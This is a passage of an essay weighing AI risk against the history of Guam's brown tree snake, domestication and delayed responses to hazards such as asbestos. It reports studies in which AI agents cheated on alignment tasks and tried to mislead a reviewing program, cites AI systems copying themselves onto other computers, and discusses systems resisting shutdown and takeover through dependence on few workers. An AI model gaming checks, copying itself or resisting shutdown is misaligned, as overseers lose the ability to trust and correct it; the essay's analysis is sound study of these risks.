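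This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but a limited one. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select its deadliest AI weapons while fully controlling which ones it copied. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside instrumental convergence, an argument that does not depend on evolution. According to this argument, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal if it is off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says that this argument rests on contested assumptions. He may be right, but the history of dog breeding does not settle whether the argument is sound.

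On competition, Boudry and Friederich point to aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and disasters are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. But everyone hears about a plane crash. Customers can see at once whether an AI agent is fast and cheap, but they might use it for years without learning that it cuts corners when nobody is checking.

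A recent experiment shows what can happen to a trait that nobody pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 AI agents at a time into a market for arithmetic. All the agents used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents all got the same problem, involving five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

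In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word fragment) they wrote. Agents initially wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where mistakes were expensive and fell from 37% to 10% where tokens were expensive. It fell because agents that wrote less did less of the working that leads to a right answer. The agents could not have planned this, since they had no memory and nobody had told them how the market paid. In a third version, the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy drifted up to 67%, which could have been chance, so the fall in the token market wasn't just a natural drift towards worse prompts.

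The result supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce a trait nobody chose, and Boudry and Friederich's claim that selectors can get good behaviour if they reward it. Real customers would soon notice, though, that nine sums in ten were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose an already known link between traits, and none of their agents became selfish. But the experiment exposes a gap in the domestication test. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts AI methods based on variation and selection as domestication when humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction. The researchers did both and still bred agents that could hardly do the job.

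### Testing before release

Developers can test an AI system on thousands of tasks before anyone relies on it, whereas an albatross chick learns what a cat does when one attacks it. Testing protects people only if the tests resemble real use, the system behaves the same way in both, and its faults are common enough to show up.

The last condition is hard to meet for rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 10,000. The chance that the tests reveal nothing is

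$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.90.$$

The developer would probably release the agent with a clean record. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, they could expect about ten catastrophes daily.

*Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry replied that the paper exaggerated how close ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", or what they do, and such tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures.

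Dog breeders also judge by behaviour, usually without bad results. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about farmers, who bred crops for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked, though some of their potatoes became poisonous. But misjudging an AI model can have wider effects than misjudging one dog, because a million copies of the model may be at work, all with the same fault.

### Access to the inside

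Developers can read and change every one of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas dog breeders can't directly adjust an animal's brain. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope relied heavily on this access in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), an early statement of the optimistic case.

Belrose and Pope compared training an AI system with bringing up a person. Parents and governments can change little of what someone experiences, and can only hope the brain learns the intended lesson. Developers choose all of an AI system's data and decide exactly which outputs to reward. The training procedure calculates how to adjust each weight to make the rewarded outputs more likely. They concluded that it would be "easy to instill our values into an AI", as quoted by a critic in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*.

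Belrose and Pope called AI systems "white boxes", which caused some confusion. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objected that having a model's weights is a huge gap away from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied in the discussion of that post that a training method with access to the weights steers a system better than one without it, and that this argument had almost nothing to do with understanding. Belrose said much the same, and added that the argument did not depend on future AI resembling today's language models.

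So the essay is mainly about choosing traits. Inspection is a separate ability that requires researchers to work out from a system's weights what it will do, and so far they can do this only partly.

The main weakness of the argument is the step from controlling the reward to controlling what a system learns. *Some quick thoughts* points out that training on human ratings produces a system whose outputs make people click the thumbs-up button, and people might not approve of the system itself. For example, an agent rewarded whenever its report persuades a reviewer that a task is finished could learn to finish tasks or to write persuasive reports. Both can earn the same reward, so the developer can fully control the reward without controlling which of the two the agent learns.

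Others accepted more of the argument and still disagreed with the conclusion. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argued that even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, competition and poor coordination could still lead to a takeover. His worry is close to Hendrycks's but doesn't depend on a theory of evolution. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks asked for a reason to expect bootstrapping to work, beyond a feeling that repeated design and testing ought to succeed. Bootstrapping means using each generation of AI to help align the next (make it behave as its developers intend).

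### Correcting what went wrong

People can kill the cats on Kerguelen but can't retrain them. The best recent evidence that developers can retrain AI is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly from Anthropic. The study is also relevant to Marks's question, because AI agents did most of the research.

The study covered ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model on one graphics chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then shared its score with the other agents and tried again.

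On each safety test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers kept a further test hidden, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

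For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method improved the score on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always showed up in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours these researchers covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

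The improvements were often partial. In runs that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete system closed only 23% of the gap for sycophancy in one comparison and 29% in another. The small models had about two to seven billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial system.

Another test came closer to Marks's question. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. About 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic eventually released. This is encouraging for bootstrapping, though the gap in ability was small and the early version had already had some alignment training.

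It also complicates the comparison with domestication. In 2024 Boudry and Friederich could write that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, was not bringing about its own successor. Now one AI model has helped shape another, although people chose the goal and the scoring method. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection by an intelligent AI system would not be blind, but the system's foresight is reassuring only if its goals match people's.

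The study strengthens Belrose and Pope's case where developers already know about a behaviour and can measure it, but it does less to support their claim about values. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the corrections survive long training on other tasks, and their agents needed a test to work towards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the more dangerous errors will come in research that people find hard to judge. AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with a critical mistake that neither they nor humans notice, leaving developers confident that a system is safe when it isn't.

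Even on these measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans (some attempts involved more than one of these). No cheating attempt became a method that the study reported. But the agents ran on a model that had completed Anthropic's full alignment training, which had not removed the behaviour. The final check on suspected cheating also used Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some. Training can also have effects that nobody foresaw. AI agents committed more serious unauthorised acts elsewhere in 2026.

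Sometimes the only safe correction is to withdraw a system. The developer must then be able to reach every copy and be willing to lose the income, as some developers were when they withheld models in 2026. *Robot Evolution*, which considers robots that could reproduce, suggests confining reproduction to a central facility that can count the offspring, test them and shut the whole process down. A company has similar control if it runs its model only on its own servers, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

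### How long AI will need people

Unlike feral cats, which feed themselves, AI systems need people to make their chips and keep the electricity on. Richards and colleagues, whose argument about visible checkpoints relied on this dependence, think it makes cooperation between AI and humans far more likely than competition. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* similarly argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help.

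People can use this power to stop AI only if they know which machines to switch off and are able and willing to do it. The power also gives AI only a weak reason to leave people alone. People similarly need plants for oxygen, but they still clear forests.

The usual reply is that AI will depend less on humans as machines take over the work, and Richards and colleagues accept that the dependence would end if machines took over all of it. But it might not shrink steadily. Even if AI did 99% of the work of making chips and electricity, humans could bring everything to a halt by refusing to do the other 1%, as long as nothing could run without it.

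Heavy automation would reduce the number of people who have to refuse. Suppose the supply chain needs ten million workers today and would need only 5,000 after automation. An AI system, or a company that profited from one, could much more easily pay, deceive or threaten 5,000 people than ten million. Everyone else would have no direct way to stop the machines, even though AI still depended on humans.

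A developer could lose this power much sooner if an AI system copied itself onto someone else's computer. The system would still depend on people for electricity, but the people supplying it might not know it was there. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They don't claim that these systems were evolving, but they think such abilities could open the way to their ecosystem scenario. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that the line between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to police until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

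## How long people on Guam took to recognise the snake

A developer's control over an AI system helps only once somebody realises there is a reason to use it. People on Guam, an American island of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific, took decades to realise they had a reason to act against the brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*). The snake arrived soon after the Second World War. It had emptied most of the island of forest birds before a biologist publicly blamed it, and few who heard her believed her.

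Unlike the albatross chicks on Kerguelen, people on Guam had a wildlife agency, visiting scientists, newspapers and a rich national government. If human foresight and shared warnings are reliable, they should have worked there.

### The snake moves north

The snake probably arrived as a stowaway in military equipment that Americans were salvaging from the New Guinea area. Accounts differ about the year. Marshall (1985), in *Guam*, dates the first sighting to 1947. Rodda and Savidge (2007), in *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species*, prefer about 1949, and Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, give about 1950. Genetic tests in the 1990s found no variation in the DNA that snakes inherit from their mothers, so the whole population may descend from one female.

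At the time, the only other snake on Guam was a small, blind burrower that people often mistook for an earthworm. In 1953 a government publication still described the island as "completely free of poisonous snakes" (Blackford 2006, *Tourism, the Environment, and the Military*). But reports of snakes four to eight feet long were already coming from Santa Rita, a village next to the naval port. *Brown tree snake (Boiga irregularis) on Guam* (McCoid 1991) traces these reports to the Governor's annual report for 1955.

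The snake then spread slowly. It was conspicuous in central Guam by the 1960s and had probably reached every part of the island by 1968, according to USGS's *Brown treesnake (Boiga irregularis) fact sheet for Pacific Island residents and travelers* (2005). That year a visiting reptile specialist caught one at Ritidian Point, the island's northern tip.

The birds disappeared in the same order. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) describes how wildlife officials noticed in the 1960s that the southern third of the island had no birds and that the empty area seemed to be spreading north. By the end of the 1970s the southern two-thirds had lost its birds. Marshall, writing earlier, put the collapse in the 1970s and thought the snake had been inconspicuous until then. The later accounts are probably right about the south, because Guam's wildlife agency stopped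 its surveys there in the 1970s, when there were no native birds or bats left to count.

In August 1978 the Division of Aquatic and Wildlife Resources proposed seven birds and two fruit bats for the US list of endangered species. (Blackford says it proposed ten birds.) By 1979 the native forest birds occupied 5–10% of their former range, though much of the forest they had disappeared from still looked suitable for them.

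Julie Savidge, an American looking for a doctoral project, heard one of the agency's biologists describe the unexplained losses at a conference in January 1980. She spent the summer of 1981 helping with a bird survey on Guam and moved there in the autumn of 1982. By then, places she had surveyed the year before were silent. In 1983 she told the American Ornithologists' Union that the evidence pointed to the snake.

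The US government listed most of the species on 27 August 1984, six years after the proposal. It had given the Guam rail, a flightless bird found nowhere else, an emergency listing that April. It did so because an air force base planned to clear the forest where the last continuous breeding population lived, which was a more familiar threat than the snake.

The listing came too late to help some birds. Marshall reported that the bridled white-eye was already too rare for captive breeding when it was listed, and was extinct by early 1985. Observers recorded the last two Guam flycatchers in March and September 1984. The rufous fantail had been accidentally left off the 1978 proposal, and by July 1984 only two or three males were still singing.

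Savidge published her full case in the journal *Ecology* in 1987. Congress passed a law on invasive species in 1990 and, according to Blackford, added a section on the brown tree snake in 1991. Federal departments, Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands formed a joint control committee in 1993. Organised control of cargo leaving Guam began around then, though Rodda and Savidge date the federal programme to 1994.

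Counts of the bird species lost also vary. Rodda and Savidge say that the snake eliminated 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding birds, including ten of the 12 forest species. Fritts and Rodda list 13 forest species, three of which survived in early 1998. Their extra species is probably the megapode, a ground-nesting bird whose loss they don't attribute to the snake. Fewer than 20 Mariana crows remained in 1998, and the species' later loss would explain why Rodda and Savidge's count leaves two survivors instead of three.

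### What residents already knew

Savidge published a questionnaire in the local paper to find out when people had last seen native birds and what problems they had with their own chickens and pigeons. Herman Muna, a technician from Guam's indigenous Chamorro people, also took it door to door. Kennedy reports in *And will birds sing?*, a biography of Savidge, that about 300 people from all over the island replied. The questions were mainly about disease, but many people complained about a snake that came into their coops at night and ate the eggs.

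Power cuts were also a clue. According to Marshall, those caused by snakes climbing into electrical equipment rose eightfold in six years and cost $13 million between 1978 and 1982. People looking for the fault could often find the electrocuted snake beside it. This evidence of an extraordinary number of snakes was available while the wildlife agency was looking for a disease.

Residents certainly knew that noisy birds and fruit bats, which they ate, had disappeared, but they may not have known what was killing the forest birds. The complaints that Kennedy describes were about poultry and pigeons. People could know that a snake was robbing henhouses without knowing that it was also emptying the forest, and someone still had to connect the two losses.

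How soon people recognised the snake also depended on where they lived. Residents of Ritidian Point became aware of snakes only around 1982, some 14 years after the specialist caught one there. Fritts and Rodda suggest that the dates people gave show when snakes became common in each area rather than when they first arrived. Northerners therefore had little warning. People around Santa Rita had been seeing large snakes since the 1950s, and somebody could have asked them about it with an inexpensive newspaper questionnaire twenty years before Savidge did.

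Rodda and colleagues recall that even when residents reported serious bites, reptile specialists at first put little faith in the reports, because most snakes in the same family are nearly harmless. By 1997 there had been more than 160 cases, about one in every 1,200 visits to Guam's emergency rooms, and the typical victim was a sleeping baby under six months old.

### Why biologists suspected disease and pesticides

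The brown tree snake hunts in trees at night, moves slowly through the leaves and looks like a drab vine. Few visitors see one. A biologist who spent months counting birds in the daytime could honestly report noticing no snakes in the forest.

Biologists also had general reasons to dismiss snakes as the cause. No reptile had ever been known to wipe out an island's birds. Most large snakes live at densities of at most a few per hectare, produce few young compared with their prey, and can go without food when prey is scarce. Ecologists therefore thought that snakes mostly took the "doomed surplus", animals that would have died of something else anyway. A good year for mice might produce more snakes, but nobody expected the snakes to make mice scarce.

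Meanwhile, two plausible explanations were already well known. DDT had poisoned birds in North America, and the US military had sprayed a lot of it on Guam. Avian malaria and pox had devastated Hawaii's native birds, and Hawaii was a closer match because Guam is also a Pacific island with introduced mosquitoes. Disease became the favoured explanation, although Kennedy says supporting evidence was lacking.

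Savidge's funding was for research on disease, the favoured explanation, so when she told her supervisor at the agency that she had to investigate other possibilities, he replied, "OK, but on your own time". But her doctoral committee at the University of Illinois insisted that she rule out the alternatives. One member, George Batzli, asked her what she would do if the government's biologists were wrong.

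Favouring disease as the explanation would have been sensible in 1975. Funding only disease research is much harder to defend, because people can then go on believing a wrong guess for as long as the tests keep coming back negative.

The way the snakes multiplied also made them easy to miss. Rodda and Savidge estimate that the population grew from about two animals to about two million in 35 years, which takes 20 doublings:

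$$2\times 2^{20}\approx 2\text{ million},\qquad \frac{35\text{ years}}{20}=1.75\text{ years per doubling}.$$

At that steady rate, Guam would have had only about 2,000 snakes halfway through, around 1967, or one for every 26 hectares. That is too few to have emptied the south of birds by then, so the snakes there must have multiplied faster at first. Even so, waiting for an obvious problem is risky, because a population that doubles regularly is scarce for most of its history and then seems to appear everywhere within a few years.

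### Savidge's evidence

Savidge still had to investigate disease as a possible cause. For *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna* (Savidge 1986), she tested wild and domestic birds for viruses, bacteria and parasites and examined 105 carcasses. She found nothing that could explain the decline.

She also ran an experiment with sentinels, healthy birds that would fall ill if a disease was present. They came from the US mainland and from Saipan, an island north of Guam. She exposed 106 of them to insects that might carry disease and protected another 80. About a third of the birds received a drug that weakened their immune systems, to make any infection easier to detect. The exposed birds were not significantly more likely to die than the protected ones.

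Several kinds of evidence implicated the snake. The birds retreated north as it spread north. Neighbouring islands had kept their birds, and the snake was the only known bird predator that lived on Guam but not on those islands. Introduced birds were declining on Guam along with native ones, so it was unlikely that they were displacing the natives. Savidge and other biologists dissected snakes and found that they had eaten native birds before those populations collapsed, then switched to introduced and domestic birds.

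Savidge then predicted that snakes would be abundant where birds were disappearing and hard to find where birds were doing well. To test this she had to catch snakes, and few people had trapped tree snakes before. She and her husband, Tom Seibert, spent a year on prototypes before settling on a funnel of tough plastic webbing baited with a live quail. They set about 15 traps in a line and immediately caught several snakes. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Savidge (1987) reports exceptionally high predation on the baited traps in areas where birds had declined, and little or none where bird numbers were stable.

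The trap results may exaggerate the difference, because snakes that have eaten all the local birds are probably hungrier and so easier to tempt with a quail. The match between the maps doesn't rule out disease, because a disease that came in through the port might also have spread from south to north.

The evidence from small mammals separates the two explanations better, because bird malaria doesn't kill rats and shrews. Savidge trapped again where other researchers had trapped before the snake came, and the number of small mammals in field habitats had fallen by 94%. In savanna, where snakes were rare, small mammals were still abundant.

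### How people received it

When Savidge spoke to a standing-room-only audience in New York in 1983, she had finished only about half of her tests, and she said that the evidence was circumstantial. Marshall writes that some of the questions and comments afterwards were "unscientific, unchivalrous, and embarrassing to the rest of us". He says few people could believe that "a mere snake" was such an efficient predator or could become numerous enough to do so much damage.

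Doug Pratt, an expert on Pacific birds who had helped to document the decline, objected that he had never seen a snake on Guam. Savidge asked whether he had been out at night. Over dinner she asked him what data would change his mind, and he said none would. Kennedy reports this after interviewing Savidge, so it is mainly Savidge's side of the story, though Marshall describes the mood in the room similarly.

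Guam's governor, Ricardo Bordallo, wasn't persuaded either. After seeing Savidge on television, he telephoned to tell her that the snake wasn't the cause, because snakes were "such innocent creatures". He directed her to investigate pesticides and followed up with a memo to the agency. In 1984 the ecologist Jared Diamond devoted a column in *Nature* to the pesticide theory. A government scientist published a reply the following year, reporting that pesticides didn't explain the decline.

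Some of the doubt was reasonable. The sceptics' best question was how many snakes there were, and in 1983 nobody could answer it. Researchers first measured the density in 1985, at a site in the north, and found about 100 snakes per hectare. According to Rodda and colleagues, that convinced many sceptics. Someone who doubted in 1983 and changed their mind after the count was behaving as a scientist should. Pratt's reported answer at dinner was different, because no count could have changed his mind.

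Not everybody took years to accept that the snake was responsible. By 1985 Marshall thought the evidence "just about fixes the entire blame upon the snake", unless the remaining disease samples revealed another cause. Pratt later apologised to Savidge and agreed that the snake had contributed. Others still suspected an undiscovered disease or pesticide after the 1987 paper.

### Four delays

The history divides into four stages. The dates for the first are rough, because nobody recorded when birds began to disappear from the south.

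| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | Birds begin to vanish from the south, about 1960 | Wildlife officials notice, mid-1960s | About 5 years |
| Finding the cause | Mid-1960s | Savidge's talk, 1983 | About 18 years |
| Having the cause accepted | 1983 | Savidge's paper in *Ecology*, 1987 | About 4 years |
| Acting on it | 1987 | Organised control of cargo, 1993 | About 6 years |

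The first three stages make up the recognition lag, so *L* was about 27 years. The last is *A*, about six years. For the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, the response window closed when the last birds disappeared around 1984, so *W* was about 24 years. The test from the beginning of this discussion was whether *L* + *A* is less than *W*, and here it is plainly not:

$$27+6=33>24.$$

The rough starting date doesn't affect the result, because *L* and *W* both count from the first losses. If those losses began in 1955 instead of 1960, *L* and *W* both grow by five years. The result depends only on whether scientists accepted the cause before or after the flycatcher disappeared, and most accepted it afterwards. Taking Marshall's verdict of 1985 as the moment of acceptance narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.

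Finding the cause took 18 of the 27 years, but the puzzle was easier than that suggests. Once Savidge was working on it full-time on Guam, she had a good suspect in about a year. Most of the delay came before anyone had the job of finding the cause. Disbelief, including that of the hostile audience in New York, added perhaps four years, far less than the long period without a proper investigation.

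### Would earlier recognition have saved the birds?

For the birds on Guam, the six-year estimate for *A* is too optimistic. Cargo control stops snakes from leaving the island but doesn't protect the birds from the two million already there. The birds needed a way to remove snakes from a whole forest, and as late as 2007 Rodda and Savidge reported that nobody had completed an eradication of brown tree snakes on any scale. Snake-proof fences that could survive Guam's storms cost at least $400 a metre. An official who had worked out in 1970 that snakes were killing the birds might still have had no way to stop them.

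Captive breeding was the one remedy that didn't require knowing what was killing the birds in the wild. It saved the Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher. It couldn't save the flycatcher, the white-eye or the fantail, because too few were left by the time the programme began.

The wildlife agency knew in 1978 that these birds were in serious trouble. Marshall doesn't explain why the listing took six years, but ignorance of the snake can't be the whole reason, since most scientists still hadn't accepted it as the cause when the government listed the species. Starting captive breeding earlier might have saved more of the birds, though small forest birds can be difficult to breed. By early 1985, 21 kingfishers had gone to the United States, but they had not yet bred.

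It's also uncertain how far the birds' naivety was to blame. In one example of it, a snake got into an aviary at night where Savidge kept six bridled white-eyes, and ate three of them as they slept in a row on a branch. The other three stayed where they were, right by the snake's snout. A researcher found the same naivety in geckos by comparing two species' responses to a simulated predator approaching at night. The native species fled 37% of the time, while the other, which people had probably introduced in prehistoric times, fled 76% of the time.

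But Fritts and Rodda think naivety was only one of several causes. The snake climbs exceptionally well, eats almost anything and hunts when most small birds can't fly safely. It also had an unusually rich supply of introduced lizards, rats and shrews, many of which could withstand the hunting. A predator that destroys its prey usually goes hungry and declines, but this one could switch to the introduced animals, so it stayed numerous while the native birds ran out.

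Alertness alone might not have saved the birds. Rodda and colleagues estimate that Guam's forest could have held at most about 26 birds per hectare, even if every species had been at its highest known density in the same place. At around 100 snakes per hectare, there would have been roughly four snakes for each bird. A wary parent might escape from the nest, but it would leave its eggs and chicks behind. Better recognition might only have moved the birds from level 1 naivety to level 3.

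The island swiftlet, a small bird that lives in caves, did not need to recognise the snake to survive. A population in the low hundreds survived in a single cave, where the birds glue their nests to a ceiling too smooth for the snake to climb. Swiftlets disappeared from caves with climbable walls.

People on Guam observed all this but were not the snake's prey. That makes the case a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, since people probably investigate faster when they are being harmed themselves. When snakes caused power cuts, people identified the cause without needing a doctoral thesis. But experts doubted the bite reports even though the victims were babies, so harm to people does not guarantee that the cause will be recognised quickly.

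Unlike the white-eyes, which had no experience of snakes, the biologists had plenty and were misled by it. Every snake they knew of was too scarce to matter, and disease had already devastated Hawaii's birds. The argument from naive prey is about missing experience, but what happened on Guam suggests that people can also go wrong by applying good experience to a case it doesn't fit.

### Saipan, Hawaii and Cocos Island

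Once people accepted that the snake was dangerous, they became much better at stopping it. In the 1950s a governor could report eight-foot snakes near the port without any visible consequence. In 1997 Hawaiian officials used traps and terriers and searched around the clock for a suspected snake from a Guam cargo plane, but they hadn't found it when the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported the story.

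Inspectors on Guam use traps, dogs and searches by torchlight around ports and airports. In trials, dog teams found 60–90% of the snakes that researchers had hidden in cargo. Traps around the airfield reduce the number of snakes that reach the cargo. Since these measures began, snakes have become very rare in cargo leaving Guam. Of the eight brown tree snakes found in Hawaii by 2007, seven arrived before the federal programme began in 1994.

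Saipan seemed to be in more danger. Rodda and colleagues counted more than 40 sightings there in six years, and a year later Fritts and Rodda described an apparent colonisation that initial control efforts had not stopped. McCoid had predicted in 1991 that training people to watch for snakes would not be enough to keep the species from spreading to other islands. But in 2007 there was still no clear evidence that the snakes were breeding on Saipan, and the island is still considered snake-free in 2026.

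The inspectors are probably not responsible for all of this. Snakes reached Hawaii at least seven times without founding a population, and most of those arrivals came before there was any organised control. A lone snake can't start a colony unless it's a female already carrying eggs or stored sperm. Some of the sightings on Saipan may also have been mistakes. The fall in arrivals is better evidence that inspections work than the absence of colonies, although the numbers are small. Recognising the snake after 33 years was still soon enough for the neighbouring islands. Their response windows are still open, so recognition that came too late for the flycatcher may have saved other birds.

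Rodda and Savidge put the annual cost of inspections at several million dollars, much of it for military cargo. They also cite an estimate that power cuts on Guam's scale would cost Hawaii $1.7 billion a year. That figure is extrapolated from a small island to a much larger economy, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the inspections would still look like good value. In this case, at least, people who take a danger seriously don't seem to be overreacting.

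Recognising the snake did not keep it off Cocos Island, a small island 2.5 kilometres off Guam's southern coast. In 1991 Cocos had no snakes and still had two species of gecko that Guam had lost. Conservationists later released captive-bred Guam rails there because it was a refuge. In 2020 biologists found a breeding population of brown tree snakes on the island. By then the species was one of the best-studied invasive animals in the world, and everybody responsible for Cocos knew what it could do.

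Knowing the snake was dangerous wasn't enough for people to notice that it had reached Cocos. People had to find a few camouflaged, nocturnal animals before the snakes bred, and they didn't. Crews have since been trapping and catching snakes there, but no one appears to have declared the island clear by 2026. If the crews succeed, the island's small size will have helped a lot. On Guam itself, nobody expects to remove the last snake soon.

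### Is Guam typical?

Other hazards have had even longer delays. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Its chapter on asbestos starts with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. A government study in 1930 found lung disease in about two-thirds of the longest-serving workers at one factory, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year. The European Union did not decide to ban the remaining uses until 1999.

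On Guam, most of the delay came from finding the cause. With asbestos, an inspector noticed the harm and identified the dust as its cause a century before the ban. After 1930, people disputed how much asbestos was safe and who would pay to replace it. New harms also kept emerging, so people could accept one danger while still disputing the next. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in the 1950s and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around 1960.

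Companies that mined and used asbestos made money from it and had reasons to resist, whereas hardly anyone profited from the brown tree snake. If people took 27 years to accept an awkward fact that threatened no industry, they may take longer to accept one that does. Such delays can do great harm. A Dutch estimate in the collection suggests that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims.

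But the editors chose their cases because people had responded late, so the collection can't show how often that happens. It even includes a chapter on the gases that damage the ozone layer, although people responded much faster to those and the case is an equally good example of success. Guam can't show how often people respond late either, because writers choose it for its very bad result, and the snake was unusually well hidden.

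The second volume tried to answer the criticism that people who want early action forget the false alarms. Its researchers examined 88 supposed false alarms and concluded that only four really were false. This is useful, but it leaves out the warnings that people heeded in time, which are hard to count because little happens afterwards. In the early 1990s Hawaiian officials intercepted an incoming snake of one kind or another about once every two weeks, and very few people have heard of any of these cases.

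## Why building a system need not bring understanding or control

Guam's biologists took so long to find out what was killing the birds partly because the snake had no designer they could ask. AI developers seem better placed, since one would expect the people who built a system to know how it works and to be able to fix it when it goes wrong.

The argument that humans are safer because they build AI assumes both that makers understand what they make and that they control it.

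### Does a maker know what he has made?

In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people fully know only what they have made themselves. Esposito explains in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* that Vico thought people could predict and control nature but never fully understand it, because God made it. They could fully understand their own theorems, languages and games.

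Esposito became interested in the subject when the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010 and wrote a motto into its DNA: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." The motto, adapted from the physicist Richard Feynman, means that building is necessary for understanding. The argument about AI depends on the reverse, that building something is enough to understand it. The institute produced a counterexample in 2016, when its researchers built a cell with only 473 genes, after removing nearly everything it could live without, and did not know what 149 of those genes did.

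A follower of Vico could reply that the researchers hadn't really made the cell, because they had copied most of its genes from nature. According to Esposito, Vico thought people know something when they can identify the causes behind it. That reply may save the principle, but it makes the principle much less useful for reassuring anyone about AI, because developers would have to show that they understand their systems before they could claim to have made them in this sense.

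In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner challenged three beliefs that had once seemed like common sense: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is a neutral tool. Winner thought modern technology had made all three doubtful, partly because technical systems had become too large and interconnected for anyone to understand as a whole.

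His criticism applies to an airliner, which no single engineer understands completely. But for each part of an airliner, there is usually someone who can explain what it is for, and the manufacturer can bring these people together. There may be no such people for an AI model, because no engineer decided what most of its parts should do.

### Wiener and Samuel

*Science* published an early version of this dispute in 1960. It began with a lecture by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone put into it and must therefore remain under human control.

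Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews earlier games and changes the weights to those that would have correlated best with winning. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent.

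Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but doubted that they would understand it in time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even though the brakes work. The owner of an automatic bottle factory may go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also worried about machines that pursued the wrong aim. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted.

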